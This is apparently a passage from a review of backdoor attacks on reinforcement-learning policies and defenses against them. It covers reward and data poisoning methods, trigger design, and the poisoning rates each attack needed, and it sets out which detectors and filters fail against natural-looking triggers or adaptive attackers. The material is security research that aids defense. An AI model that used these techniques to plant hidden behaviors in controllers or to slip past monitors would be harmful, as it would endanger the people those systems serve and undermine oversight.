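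In another test, Xu and Singh capped the total reward change and stopped the attack when it reached the cap. On MountainCar, the largest cap was 72,000, an average of 0.3 per step over 240,000 steps, which allowed 24,000 penalties of 3 for wrong actions. On HalfCheetah, the largest cap averaged 7.5 per step over 600,000 steps, with penalties of up to 50. In both tasks, the learner's actions quickly moved close to the target and stayed there for a long time, then sometimes drifted away slowly late in training. An attack that also rewarded target actions reached the cap much sooner, and the learner recovered faster. Training on unaltered rewards after the attack stops can thus undo its effect, which would also be a problem for a backdoor with a natural trigger.

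These experiments are policy replacement because the target policy applies in every state and no signal switches it on. The attacker doesn't need the learner to remain good at the original task. The target policy may score well if the attacker chooses an expert one, but the learner still has only that one behavior, rather than a normal behavior and a hidden one.

The target policy could, in principle, be a normal policy with one exception in a rare situation. But the average distance over all steps would barely change if the learner missed the exception. If the situation makes up 0.01% of steps, getting it wrong every time adds only 0.0001 to the average. A learner with a distance of 0.02 on Acrobot could have learned almost all of the target policy without learning the exception, which is the part a backdoor attacker wants.

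### Attacks that leave rewards alone

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, implanted target actions in Atari policies by making tiny changes to the training images. They didn't alter rewards or actions. The attacker first works out how the network's parameters would have to move to make the target action more likely when the trigger is shown. The attacker then adjusts the training images so that ordinary training moves the parameters in the same direction. If $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient from the altered data and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient the attacker wants, the attack minimizes

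$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

This is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction. BadRL uses a related idea to fit its trigger.

On Breakout, Foley and colleagues altered 5% of the data, changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger was a watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. When the watermark was present, the policy gave the target action an average probability between 97% and 99.5%, whichever of the four actions was the target.

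Seaquest was harder. The trigger was a single game state that the agent hadn't seen in training, and Foley and colleagues altered 25% of the data. The agent took the target action in that state with a probability of 93% for left, 85% for down-left and 66% for down, but average scores in these three cases fell from 1,696 without tampering to between 842 and 948. The score didn't fall when the target action was up-right, which is close to the move that untampered agents prefer in that state.

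The attack requires access to the network's parameters during training. When Foley and colleagues computed the changes on a separate network instead, the attack failed on Breakout even with 100% of the data altered.

Daze, an attack by Rathbun and colleagues, can implant a triggered behavior without access to the parameters or the rewards. A tampered simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the policy then takes the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger instead of carrying out the action, and training continues. If the policy takes any other action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps and marks the observations from these "dazed" states with a second pattern. The victim's own code computes the reward for whatever happens, and the attack doesn't alter it.

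The cart in front of the shelf shows why this works. Braking is worth 8, driving forward is worth −5, and the policy's usual mix of the two is worth 6.7. Suppose turning left and turning right are each worth 3. A random action is then worth $(8-5+3+3)/4=2.25$ on average. When the trigger appears, choosing the target action, "forward", returns the cart to a state worth 6.7, while choosing "brake" leads to a random action worth 2.25, or less if the random actions continue. Apart from a small discount for the lost step, "forward" is therefore worth over 4 more than "brake" without any change to the reward.

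With reward poisoning, a more harmful target action requires a larger bonus. The harm doesn't matter during training with Daze, because the simulator never carries out the target action when the trigger is present. The attack depends instead on how badly random actions perform. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy for the tampered simulator always takes the target action in triggered states and is also the best for the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which they consider true of nearly all tasks of practical interest.

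They tested Daze on four Atari games, adding the trigger on 0.3% of steps.

| Game | Triggered steps | Dazed steps | ASR | Clean return | Return of an untampered policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

Daze's ASR was between 92% and 99% on three simulated robots, with the trigger on 1% of steps. Here an action counted as a success if every part of it was within 0.2 of the target.

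Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the dazed steps make Daze's effective poisoning rate higher than that of the reward-based attacks. Triggered and dazed steps together made up 0.53% of training on Frogger and 3% on Half Cheetah, one of the simulated robots, where dazed steps accounted for 2%. They say that a higher trigger rate didn't help the other attacks, and that they didn't try to minimize the number of dazed steps.

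An experiment on Hopper, the one-legged robot, separates the number of triggers from the strength of the punishment. The daze factor $k$ sets how many random steps follow a wrong action.

| Daze factor | ASR, trigger on 0.25% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

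Showing the trigger eight times as often didn't help with $k=1$, but the lowest rate was enough with $k=16$. The punishment here plays the same role as the size of the bonus in TrojDRL.

### How much the reward contributes

An attacker can implant a backdoor without tampering with rewards. In Daze, the attacker leaves rewards alone, but the learner still depends on them because the unaltered rewards for random actions make the other actions look bad. Foley and colleagues' attack goes further by directly pushing the network's parameters toward the target action.

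Altering rewards seems to let an attacker alter fewer steps when the reward changes can be as large as necessary. On Q\*bert, SleeperNets reached an ASR of 100% with a budget of 0.03% of steps, while Daze altered 0.42% in total. Part of this 14-fold difference may be because nobody has tried to find the smallest share of steps Daze needs to alter on Q\*bert.

The advantage disappears when rewards must stay within their normal range. On Frogger, with the trigger on 0.3% of steps, SleeperNets had an ASR of 0% under this restriction, while Daze had 99.9%. Rathbun and colleagues similarly found that Q-Incept failed on the network-defense task without its rewritten actions. On hard tasks with rewards in the normal range, most of the effect therefore comes from breaking the link between an action and its consequences. On easier tasks, such as most of TrojDRL's Atari games, forced actions added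 little.

None of these studies measures the smallest number of reward changes that can implant a triggered behavior when the attacker changes nothing else. LavaWorld comes closest, but Ashcraft and Karra neither counted the altered rewards nor tried using fewer. Finding the minimum would require a task with a natural trigger of known frequency and a series of training runs in which the attacker alters the reward on a smaller share of the visits each time.

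## Do the low figures hold for robots, continuous control and recorded datasets?

Most of the poisoning rates below 0.03% come from video games. Studies of a physical robot and of recorded datasets used rates of 5% or 10%, which are hundreds of times higher. The number of altered steps differs much less, since the attacks at those rates altered from about half to about ten times as many steps as TrojDRL did on Atari. The percentages are higher partly because the runs were shorter and the target behaviors more complicated. These studies also did not look for the lowest rate that would work.

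### What changes when the policy controls a machine

A robot's policy usually outputs several continuous values, such as the torque on each joint, so the attacker has to reward a region around the target action. Li and colleagues, for example, give the backdoor reward whenever the action is within a small distance of the target.

A learner rarely finds such a region by accident. Suppose each of the $d$ numbers runs from −1 to 1, and the policy explores evenly across that range and must come within 0.2 of the target on all of them. The chance of success on one step is then $0.2^d$, provided the target isn't near the edge of the range.

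| Policy | Numbers to set | Chance of hitting the region | Expected hits in 1,000 triggered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged robot) | 6 | 0.0064% | 0.06 |

On Half-Cheetah, a learner could finish a run without ever collecting the bonus. An attacker can avoid this by forcing the target action on some steps, as Li and colleagues do. The attacker can also make the reward fall gradually with distance from the target, as Xu and Singh do in their policy replacement attack, so that the learner gets information from every action about which way to move.

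Forced actions can also teach more per step here than in a game. Many continuous policies draw each number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an update pushes the mean in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a forced action of 0.8 pushes the mean eight times as hard as an action of 0.1 with the same advantage. Training code often limits such large updates, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

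A distinctive trigger is harder to make from sensor readings than from pixels. The Hopper policy receives 11 numbers and the Half-Cheetah policy 17, while an Atari policy receives thousands of pixels, many of which never change. If an attacker sets one joint velocity to an ordinary value, the result may look much like an unaltered state. Training on unaltered examples then counteracts training on the altered ones, so the attacker needs a higher poisoning rate. An impossible velocity would avoid the overlap, but a simple check on the sensor would catch it.

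Runs are often shorter too. TrojDRL's rate of 0.025% would mark 750 steps on Safety Car but only 25 on Highway Merge, where SleeperNets failed even with 100.

### Simulated robots

Li and colleagues don't give a poisoning rate for their attack, TooBadRL, because it keeps adjusting the interval $I$ between triggers. Let $P$ be the policy's ordinary performance on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changes the interval in two situations:

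$$I\leftarrow\begin{cases}\dfrac{I}{1+(1-\mathrm{ASR})} & \text{if the ASR is below }0.5\\[2mm] I\,\big(1+(1-P)\big) & \text{if the ASR is at least }0.5\text{ but }P\text{ is below }0.5\end{cases}$$

With an interval of 100 steps and an ASR of 20%, for example, the attack would shorten the interval to about 56.

The tampering starts only once the policy's scores have stopped improving. When Li and colleagues tampered with Hopper from the first step, the policy's ordinary performance stayed near zero throughout the run. When they fixed the starting point in advance, they usually had to wait until 40% to 50% of the way through the run for both the ASR and ordinary performance to come close to their best values. TrojDRL spread its marked steps across entire Atari runs without this problem, perhaps because it marked only one step in 4,000.

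The table gives TooBadRL's ASR on the five tasks that involve continuous motor control.

| Task | PPO | TRPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98.3% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| BipedalWalker | 94.8% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 91.8% | 78.2% | 56.3% |
| Pendulum | 89.9% | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 89.4% | 76.4% | 53.8% |

Li and colleagues' introduction gives higher ASRs with PPO for two of these tasks, 98.0% on BipedalWalker and 97.1% on Pendulum. Those figures match scores later in the paper that combine ASR with clean performance, so the introduction probably mislabels them.

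The learning algorithm makes a large difference. A2C, a simpler actor-critic method, had both a lower ASR and lower clean performance than PPO, so it may have learned everything less well. That doesn't explain the results for TRPO. On Hopper, its clean performance was about as good as PPO's, but its ASR was 20 percentage points lower. TRPO restricts how far each update can change the policy, so it may need more triggered steps.

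The attack worked despite the small number of sensor readings. With PPO on Hopper, a trigger in one well-chosen reading gave an ASR of 96.7%, and a trigger in all the readings gave 98.2%. The choice of reading mattered much more than the number, since a randomly chosen one could bring the combined score below 0.2. The trigger value also had to be accurate. When Li and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.1 while searching for it, the combined score fell to around 0.2 or lower on several tasks.

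### Policies with a safety limit

In safety-constrained learning, the environment assigns a cost to dangerous events as well as giving rewards, and the policy must keep each episode's total cost below a threshold. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) implanted backdoors that make a policy ignore this limit. Their simulated agents had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards. The trigger was five vases arranged in a cross, which an attacker could set up without tampering with the agent's sensors.

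Their attacker has two reference policies, one that respects the limit and one that cares only about reward. In triggered episodes, training pulls the victim toward the unsafe policy's action $a^{+}$ and away from the safe policy's action $a^{-}$. In ordinary episodes, the two actions swap roles. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,J(\pi(s),a^{+})-(1-\lambda)\,J(\pi(s),a^{-})$$

where $J$ measures the distance between actions and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The attacker controls this loss and leaves rewards unchanged. The results therefore concern how many examples the behavior takes to learn, not how many reward changes.

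Guo and colleagues triggered about 4% to 20% of training episodes. The trigger pushed the average cost above the limit of 25 in 41 of 45 combinations of task, algorithm and rate. Three of the four failures came at the lowest rate. On the task with a four-legged agent, the effect weakened further as the rate fell toward 1%. Costs varied widely between episodes, so a few very dangerous episodes could lift an average above the limit.

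The vase arrangement did not make untampered safe policies much more dangerous. On the car task, for example, average cost under one safe algorithm was 32.2 without the arrangement and 30.6 with it.

### A robot outside the simulator

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tests backdoors on a TurtleBot3 that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The policy receives a camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor but can't control the distance readings, which change with the robot's position. The policy therefore has to recognize the patch alongside many different sets of readings.

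The study's attack, DGBA, uses an image generator to produce many versions of the patch and varies their size, brightness and contrast. It starts with a policy already trained to navigate in a simulator and fine-tunes it for 200 rounds of 2,048 steps. In each round, the attack picks the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, adds a patch to their images and trains the policy directly on the target command. Like Guo and colleagues' attack, it leaves the rewards unchanged.

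Five percent of the 2,048 steps in each round is 102 steps, or 20,400 in total. TrojDRL marked about as many steps on Atari (20,000), but the 5% rate here is 200 times higher. The rate would be lower if the earlier training were counted as part of the run.

The study also trained policies with three earlier attacks, using the same 5% budget and the same variations in the patch's appearance. It then measured how often the physical robot carried out the target behavior after seeing the patch, and how often it reached its goal when no patch was present.

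| Attack | Target behavior, PPO | Goal reached, PPO | Target behavior, TRPO | Goal reached, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

SleeperNets had reached an ASR of 100% on six simulated tasks with budgets of 0.5% or less, so too few altered steps are unlikely to explain its 21.3%. Large value gaps are also unlikely to be the main cause, because one wrong command would seldom make a crash unavoidable. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, and with about seven scans per second, the robot moves only about 3 cm between scans.

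The more likely problem is recognizing the patch. Replacing DGBA's varied patches with a single fixed one lowered its success with PPO from 83.5% to 43.4%, and removing the variations in appearance lowered it to 56.7%. But these results all come from the physical robot, so it is unclear whether the policy never learned the backdoor or learned it in the simulator and then failed to recognize a printed patch.

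Choosing steps at random lowered DGBA's success to 51.6%. The choice of states therefore seems to matter more here than in the Atari experiments, at least when the attacker trains the target action directly. Doubling the rate to 10% raised success only to 88.7%. At 15%, success was 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch.

### Learning from recorded data

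In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed set of records and never acts in the environment. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. An attacker only has to edit the dataset before someone downloads it. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) attacked nine offline algorithms on three simulated robots and a simulated car.

Their attacker first trains a policy on the dataset to earn as little reward as possible. In each record to be poisoned, the attacker replaces the recorded action with the one this policy would take in that state, adds the trigger, and raises the reward to the 75th percentile of unaltered rewards. On the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. On the car, it is a small white patch in the corner of the camera image.

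| Task | Records in the dataset | Records altered at 10% | Average return lost when the trigger appears for 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 53.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 64.7% |
| Lane keeping (car) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 47.4% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed only 3.4% worse on average than untampered ones. To check whether the trigger would disrupt any policy, poisoned or not, Gong and colleagues showed it to both kinds every 20 steps. Untampered policies lost 3.3% of their return, while poisoned ones lost 27.4%.

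Lost return differs from ASR because a policy could take the attacker's action every time and still lose little. Gong and colleagues also tested the three robots with 20 triggered steps spread evenly over an episode of 1,000. The robots then lost only 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9% of their return, because they had time to recover between triggers. This also suggests that a single wrong action usually has a small value gap, as in Breakout.

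*CS-GBA* reduced the rate to 5%. Its attacker trains a value estimate $Q$ on the clean dataset and chooses the records that this estimate predicts worst, meaning those with the largest error

$$\left|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right|$$

The next table shows results on Walker2d with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions that are unusual in the data.

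| Attack | Records altered | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE, random records | 10% | 3,402 | 1,336 |
| CS-GBA, random records | 5% | 3,485 | 2,972 |
| CS-GBA, chosen records | 5% | 3,430 | 452 |
| CS-GBA, chosen records | 10% | 2,382 | 213 |

Choosing which records to poison made a large difference in this test, but the benefit depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. With the trigger every 20 steps, the return after the 5% attack was 3,166 with chosen records and 3,290 with random ones. More poisoning also did more harm to ordinary behavior. On Hopper, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% cut the return without the trigger from 1,941 to 937.

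### Why the offline rates are so high

One reason is that these rates aren't minimums. Gong and colleagues tested 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and chose 10% because higher rates damaged ordinary performance more. The *CS-GBA* experiments used 5% and 10%. Neither set of results shows that an attack at 1% or 0.1% would fail.

An attacker should, if anything, need to alter fewer records when the dataset is fixed. PPO uses each step a few times and then discards it, whereas an offline learner can reuse a poisoned record throughout training. Gong and colleagues trained for 500,000 "epochs". If each was a single update on 256 records, a common batch size, the learner would have used each record in a million-record dataset about 128 times. An offline learner also receives no later stream of unpoisoned data that could make the network forget the trigger.

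The lack of fresh exploration helps the attacker as well. An offline learner can't try the target action, but the attacker can write it into the data. In *CS-GBA*, the altered record keeps the state $s'$ that followed the original action. The harmful action $\tilde a$ therefore appears to lead to the same future as the honest action $a$:

$$Q(\delta(s),\tilde a)=\tilde r+\gamma V(s'),\qquad Q(s,a)=r+\gamma V(s')$$

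The two values differ only by $\tilde r-r$. If the attacker sets $\tilde r$ at the 75th percentile of the recorded rewards, the harmful action looks better than the honest one in about three quarters of randomly chosen records. Q-Incept uses the same false link between an action and its outcome, but an online learner might later discover the action's real outcome by acting in the environment.

Algorithms that penalize unusual actions are somewhat harder to attack. CQL, for example, may give a strange action a low value despite its high recorded reward. CS-GBA works around this by starting from the recorded action and changing it in small steps that lower its estimated value. The triggered return on Walker2d was 452 with this method, compared with 994 when actions were chosen BAFFLE's way.

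The resistance seems too small to explain a rate hundreds of times higher. In Gong and colleagues' tests with 20 triggered steps in a row, CQL lost 49.5% of its return, while the average loss across all nine algorithms was about 57%. Penalizing unusual actions may even help the attacker once the network recognizes the trigger, because the only actions in the data for triggered states are the harmful ones, which makes the good actions unusual.

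Behavioral cloning, another of the nine algorithms, copies recorded actions and ignores rewards, yet it still lost 59.9% of its return. For this algorithm, the altered actions caused the whole loss, and the attacker could have left every reward unchanged.

The complexity of the target behavior is a more convincing reason for using many records. TrojDRL teaches one button press for all triggered states, whereas BAFFLE teaches a different harmful action for each state, and each robot action consists of three to six numbers. The network therefore has to learn what amounts to a second policy. Ashcraft and Karra's attack on the game Boxing also taught a whole style of play, and it used millions of triggered frames.

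The trigger probably adds to the difficulty, because median sensor values are common in unpoisoned data. CS-GBA instead picks a reading that normally moves with others and sets it to its 95th percentile, which makes the combination unusual. Replacing this trigger with median values on Hopper lowered the policy's return when the trigger was absent from 1,941 to 978. A test with one fixed target action, a distinctive trigger and far fewer altered records would show how much these two factors matter.

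### Comparing numbers of altered steps

The table compares attacks by the number of steps or records they altered. For SleeperNets and Q-Incept, it counts triggered steps but not the adjustments to preceding rewards. The CS-GBA figure is based on an assumed dataset size of one million records, the size Gong and colleagues list for Walker2D.

| Attack and task | Rate | Steps or records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
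| SleeperNets, Highway Merge | 0.25% | 250 | ASR 95.1% |
| Q-Incept, Safety Car | 0.05% | 1,500 | ASR 100% |
| TrojDRL, Atari | 0.025% | 20,000 | ASR 99% to 100% |
| DGBA, TurtleBot3 with PPO | 5% | 20,400 | target behavior in 83.5% of trials |
| BAFFLE, lane keeping | 10% | 10,000 | 47% of return lost |
| CS-GBA, Walker2d with CQL | 5% | 50,000 | 87% of return lost |
| BAFFLE, Hopper | 10% | 200,000 | 63% of return lost |

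BAFFLE's rate is 400 times TrojDRL's, but on the lane-keeping task BAFFLE altered half as many records as TrojDRL. The smallest number in the table comes from a driving simulation, so continuous motion and short runs don't by themselves require many changes. SleeperNets had two advantages there, however: the agent chose from a short list of actions, and the attack could use rewards of any size.

The number of reward changes needed is harder to estimate for infrastructure controllers. Q-Incept's 50,000 triggered steps on the network-defense task CAGE-2 included many rewritten actions, and the *Stop-and-Go* attack on a traffic-congestion controller changed no rewards, so neither result shows how many reward changes an attacker would need for traffic signals, a power grid or a building's energy system.

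## Can a defender detect or remove so few changes?

A defender can look for tampering in the reward log, the stored training data, the finished policy or the running controller. A low poisoning rate mainly hides an attack from statistical searches of the log and the data. Once training is over, the number of altered steps matters less than the type of trigger. Several defenses can neutralize a trigger that is a conspicuous patch, but some fail when the trigger resembles an ordinary observation.

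### Altered rewards in the log

Checking the average reward would do little to help a defender detect so few changes. The delivery cart's total reward change of 2,000 would move the average over 10 million steps by at most 0.0002. If the unaltered rewards are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, chance alone typically moves it by about 0.0003.

An exact check doesn't have this problem. The defender runs a trusted copy of the reward code on the logged states and actions, then compares the results with the rewards the learner received. Unlike a range check, this also exposes wrong values within the normal range. If the attacker altered $C$ rewards and the defender recomputes a random share $q$ of all steps, the chance of checking at least one altered reward is

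$$1-(1-q)^{C}$$

Recomputing the rewards for 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of catching an attack that altered 250 rewards, and would almost certainly catch TrojDRL's 20,000 changes. Recomputing 0.1% would catch the smaller attack only 22% of the time. The check requires reward code and state logs that the attacker couldn't edit, and any randomness in the rewards must be reproducible. None of the defense experiments below tests this check, so it remains a recommendation.

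### Why clustering the training data fails

Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, a defense for image classifiers, on a backdoored Breakout policy. The defender takes the inputs on which the network chose a given action and splits them into two groups based on their activations in the network's last layer. If the network has a backdoor, one group should contain the triggered inputs.

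The 20,000 poisoned samples among 80 million formed no cluster of their own. Even when 10% of the samples were poisoned, the poisoned ones fell inside one of the two clean clusters. Those clusters apparently reflected two different reasons why the policy chose the target action on clean inputs. Splitting the samples into three clusters isolated the poisoned ones, but Kiourti and colleagues could recognize them only because they already knew which samples they had poisoned.

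A rough calculation shows why low rates are so difficult. The clustering algorithm chooses the split that removes the most variance. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the samples is poisoned and lies at a distance $D$ from the clean ones, which follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in their widest direction. Separating the poisoned samples removes $\rho(1-\rho)D^2$ of the variance, while cutting the clean samples in half removes about $2\sigma^2/\pi$. The poisoned samples therefore get their own cluster only if

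$$\frac{D}{\sigma}>\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

The required distance is about 2.7 standard deviations when 10% of samples are poisoned, 8 at 1% and 50 at 0.025%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the threshold depends on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. The same 20,000 poisoned samples can therefore be harder to detect in a longer training run.

Another method, spectral signatures, removes the samples with the most unusual activations and retrains the network on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues point out that retraining is hard here because the stored states have no correct action labels, and training in the environment again could add new poisoned steps. Both methods also need the training data, which an attacker who runs the training can withhold.

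### Searching the finished policy for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, also designed for classifiers, needs only the trained network and some inputs. For each action $a$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the policy choose that action on almost any input:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[-\log\pi\big((1-m)\circ s+m\circ\Delta,\ a\big)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

As before, $m$ marks the pixels to overwrite and $\Delta$ holds their new values. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favors small patches. If one action needs a much smaller patch than the others, the policy probably has a backdoor. The search doesn't depend on how many training steps the attacker altered, so altering only a few doesn't directly help the attacker avoid detection.

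On Breakout, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern close to the real grey square from a policy with a targeted backdoor. It failed on the untargeted backdoor, where the trigger makes the policy act at random, and produced a different wrong pattern for each of the four actions. Evading the search this way took at least four times as many marked steps as the targeted attack. A larger patch might evade a search for small ones with less poisoning, because Kiourti and colleagues found that smaller patterns need more of it. Cui and colleagues report that neither Neural Cleanse nor the projection defense described below worked against BadRL's fitted triggers.

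Some triggers are sequences of moves by an opponent, so they have no patch to recover. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains an opponent to make the policy lose reward and treats an abnormally large loss as evidence of a backdoor. It found every backdoor tested when it repeated the search from at least three random starting conditions. To remove a backdoor, it retrains the policy to respond well to the moves it found. In some games, 1,500 samples were enough for this retraining.

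*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search in a simulator. The search tries possible moves, or possible patches in Atari games, and explores further wherever the policy's reward drops. It detected over 99% of triggers in a contest between simulated humanoids. In hard-to-detect cases on a simulated wireless network, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points. Using the search results to replan the policy's actions during play raised the policy's win rate in the humanoid contest from 35% to 53%.

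Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. A solid 3×3 square on an 84×84 image has about 1.7 million combinations of position and shade, few enough to test in a simulator. If each of the nine pixels can have its own shade, there are more than $10^{21}$ patterns for every position. The search then depends on partly correct patterns lowering the reward, which they won't do if the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger.

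### Filtering out the trigger

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to find the trigger. Their defense removes any variation from an observation that doesn't occur in clean experience. The defender runs the policy in a trigger-free environment, collects $n$ states and calculates the directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ in which those states vary, from most to least. The $d$ directions with the most variation form the safe subspace $E$. The policy then sees only

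$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iu_i^{\top}s$$

where states are measured from their average. Suppose one corner of the cart's camera image always has the same shade. Clean images don't vary there, so the projection resets those pixels to their usual value, whatever patch the attacker displays.

With high probability, the protected policy satisfies

$$V^{*}-V_{\text{protected}}\ \le\ \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}+\varepsilon$$

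Here $V^{*}$ is the best possible value in the clean task, and $V_{\text{protected}}$ is the value the policy achieves while the attacker is free to show triggers. $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean states in direction $i$, and $L$ limits how sharply the policy's choices can change between similar observations. The square-root term is the cost of discarding some honest variation, and it vanishes if clean states never vary in the discarded directions. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from having limited clean data. With other constants fixed, the number of samples needed grows as

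$$n\sim\frac{dD}{(\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1})^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in a state. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The poisoning rate doesn't appear in either formula, so the guarantee holds however few steps the attacker altered.

The guarantee assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, that the policy is optimal when no trigger is present, and that the size of triggered observations is limited on average. In practice, the defender also has to choose $d$ well, because keeping too many or too few directions worsened performance in both games that Bharti and colleagues tested.

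Those games were Boxing, where the policy reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, and Breakout, where each state contains 28,224 pixel values. The Boxing trigger changed a byte that is normally always 0, and the Breakout trigger was a 6×6 square. With enough clean samples, the protected policies regained their normal scores even with the trigger present. The experiments used up to 24 clean samples for Boxing and 36,864 for Breakout. Uddin and colleagues make the same assumption about the trigger in their work on mobile-network controllers and report 100% recovery with as few as eight clean states.

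The assumption fails for a trigger made of ordinary parts. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used a missing tile in Breakout's wall as the trigger. Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so the projection left the gap in place and the policy's score did not recover. The cart's trigger, a red pallet next to a blue barrel, would probably survive the projection for the same reason. Vyas and colleagues also found that the defense took several days to run, longer than it took to train the policy.

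### Monitoring the running controller

Vyas and colleagues then looked for triggers in the policy network's activations. They used LavaWorld, the grid task from Ashcraft and Karra's work on natural triggers, and recorded the normal range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes. Their detector flags an episode if too many of these neurons fall outside their 2nd to 98th percentiles. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it.

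A 3% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If the cart makes 10,000 trips and an attacker shows the trigger on one of them, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms and have a 92% chance of catching the attack. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human after an alarm, which would be practical only if alarms were much rarer.

The problem is worse for detectors that judge every step. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to 20,000 episodes of normal behavior. Its predictions are more uncertain for states and actions unlike those in the episodes, so high uncertainty is a warning sign. On three Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors, a triggered step received a higher score than an ordinary one about 86% of the time, compared with 71% for Neural Cleanse and 90% for STRIP, a classifier defense that also needs the policy's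 action probabilities.

Against Q-Incept, an attack that keeps rewards in their normal range, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps on Pong and 80% on Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of ordinary steps. At that rate, a detector on the cart, which makes ten decisions a second, would raise about one false alarm a second.

Guo and Huang also tested attackers who adapt to the detector by making the harmful behavior look more normal. The attack usually poisons 20% of the data, but the disguised backdoor failed to form at rates up to 40%. At higher rates it formed, but ordinary performance fell and the uncertainty score rose again. These rates can't be converted into numbers of reward changes because the attack works through imitation, but they suggest that a backdoor requires more poisoning if it must also evade a detector.

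An attacker who supplies the finished controller doesn't need to poison any steps. Guo and Huang tested controllers with an if-statement that switches to a harmful policy when the trigger appears. Neural Cleanse and STRIP did no better than chance on these, while PolicyGuard did about as well as before.

*BehaviorGuard* compares the policy's action probabilities with their averages in clean runs, using the score

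$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at step $t$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. After five unusually high scores in a row, the defense starts replacing half of the policy's actions, chosen at random. The table shows average scores from the study's tests against TrojDRL.

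| Defense | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger shown | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | 318 | 397 |
| Subspace projection | 212 | 221 | 282 | 429 |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 |

BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and the later method SHINE both reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. SHINE had the highest scores when the trigger was present, but Plan2Cleanse reports that its published results could not be reproduced, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author. Preparing SHINE and running 1,000 episodes took 6.8 hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard.

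Keeping altered rewards within their normal range seems to make a backdoor harder to remove. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, BIRD's score fell from 0.88 against ordinary attacks to 0.64 against attacks that kept rewards in that range, and SHINE's fell from 1.07 to 0.72. BehaviorGuard's score did not fall; it was 1.05 against ordinary attacks and 1.09 against the others.

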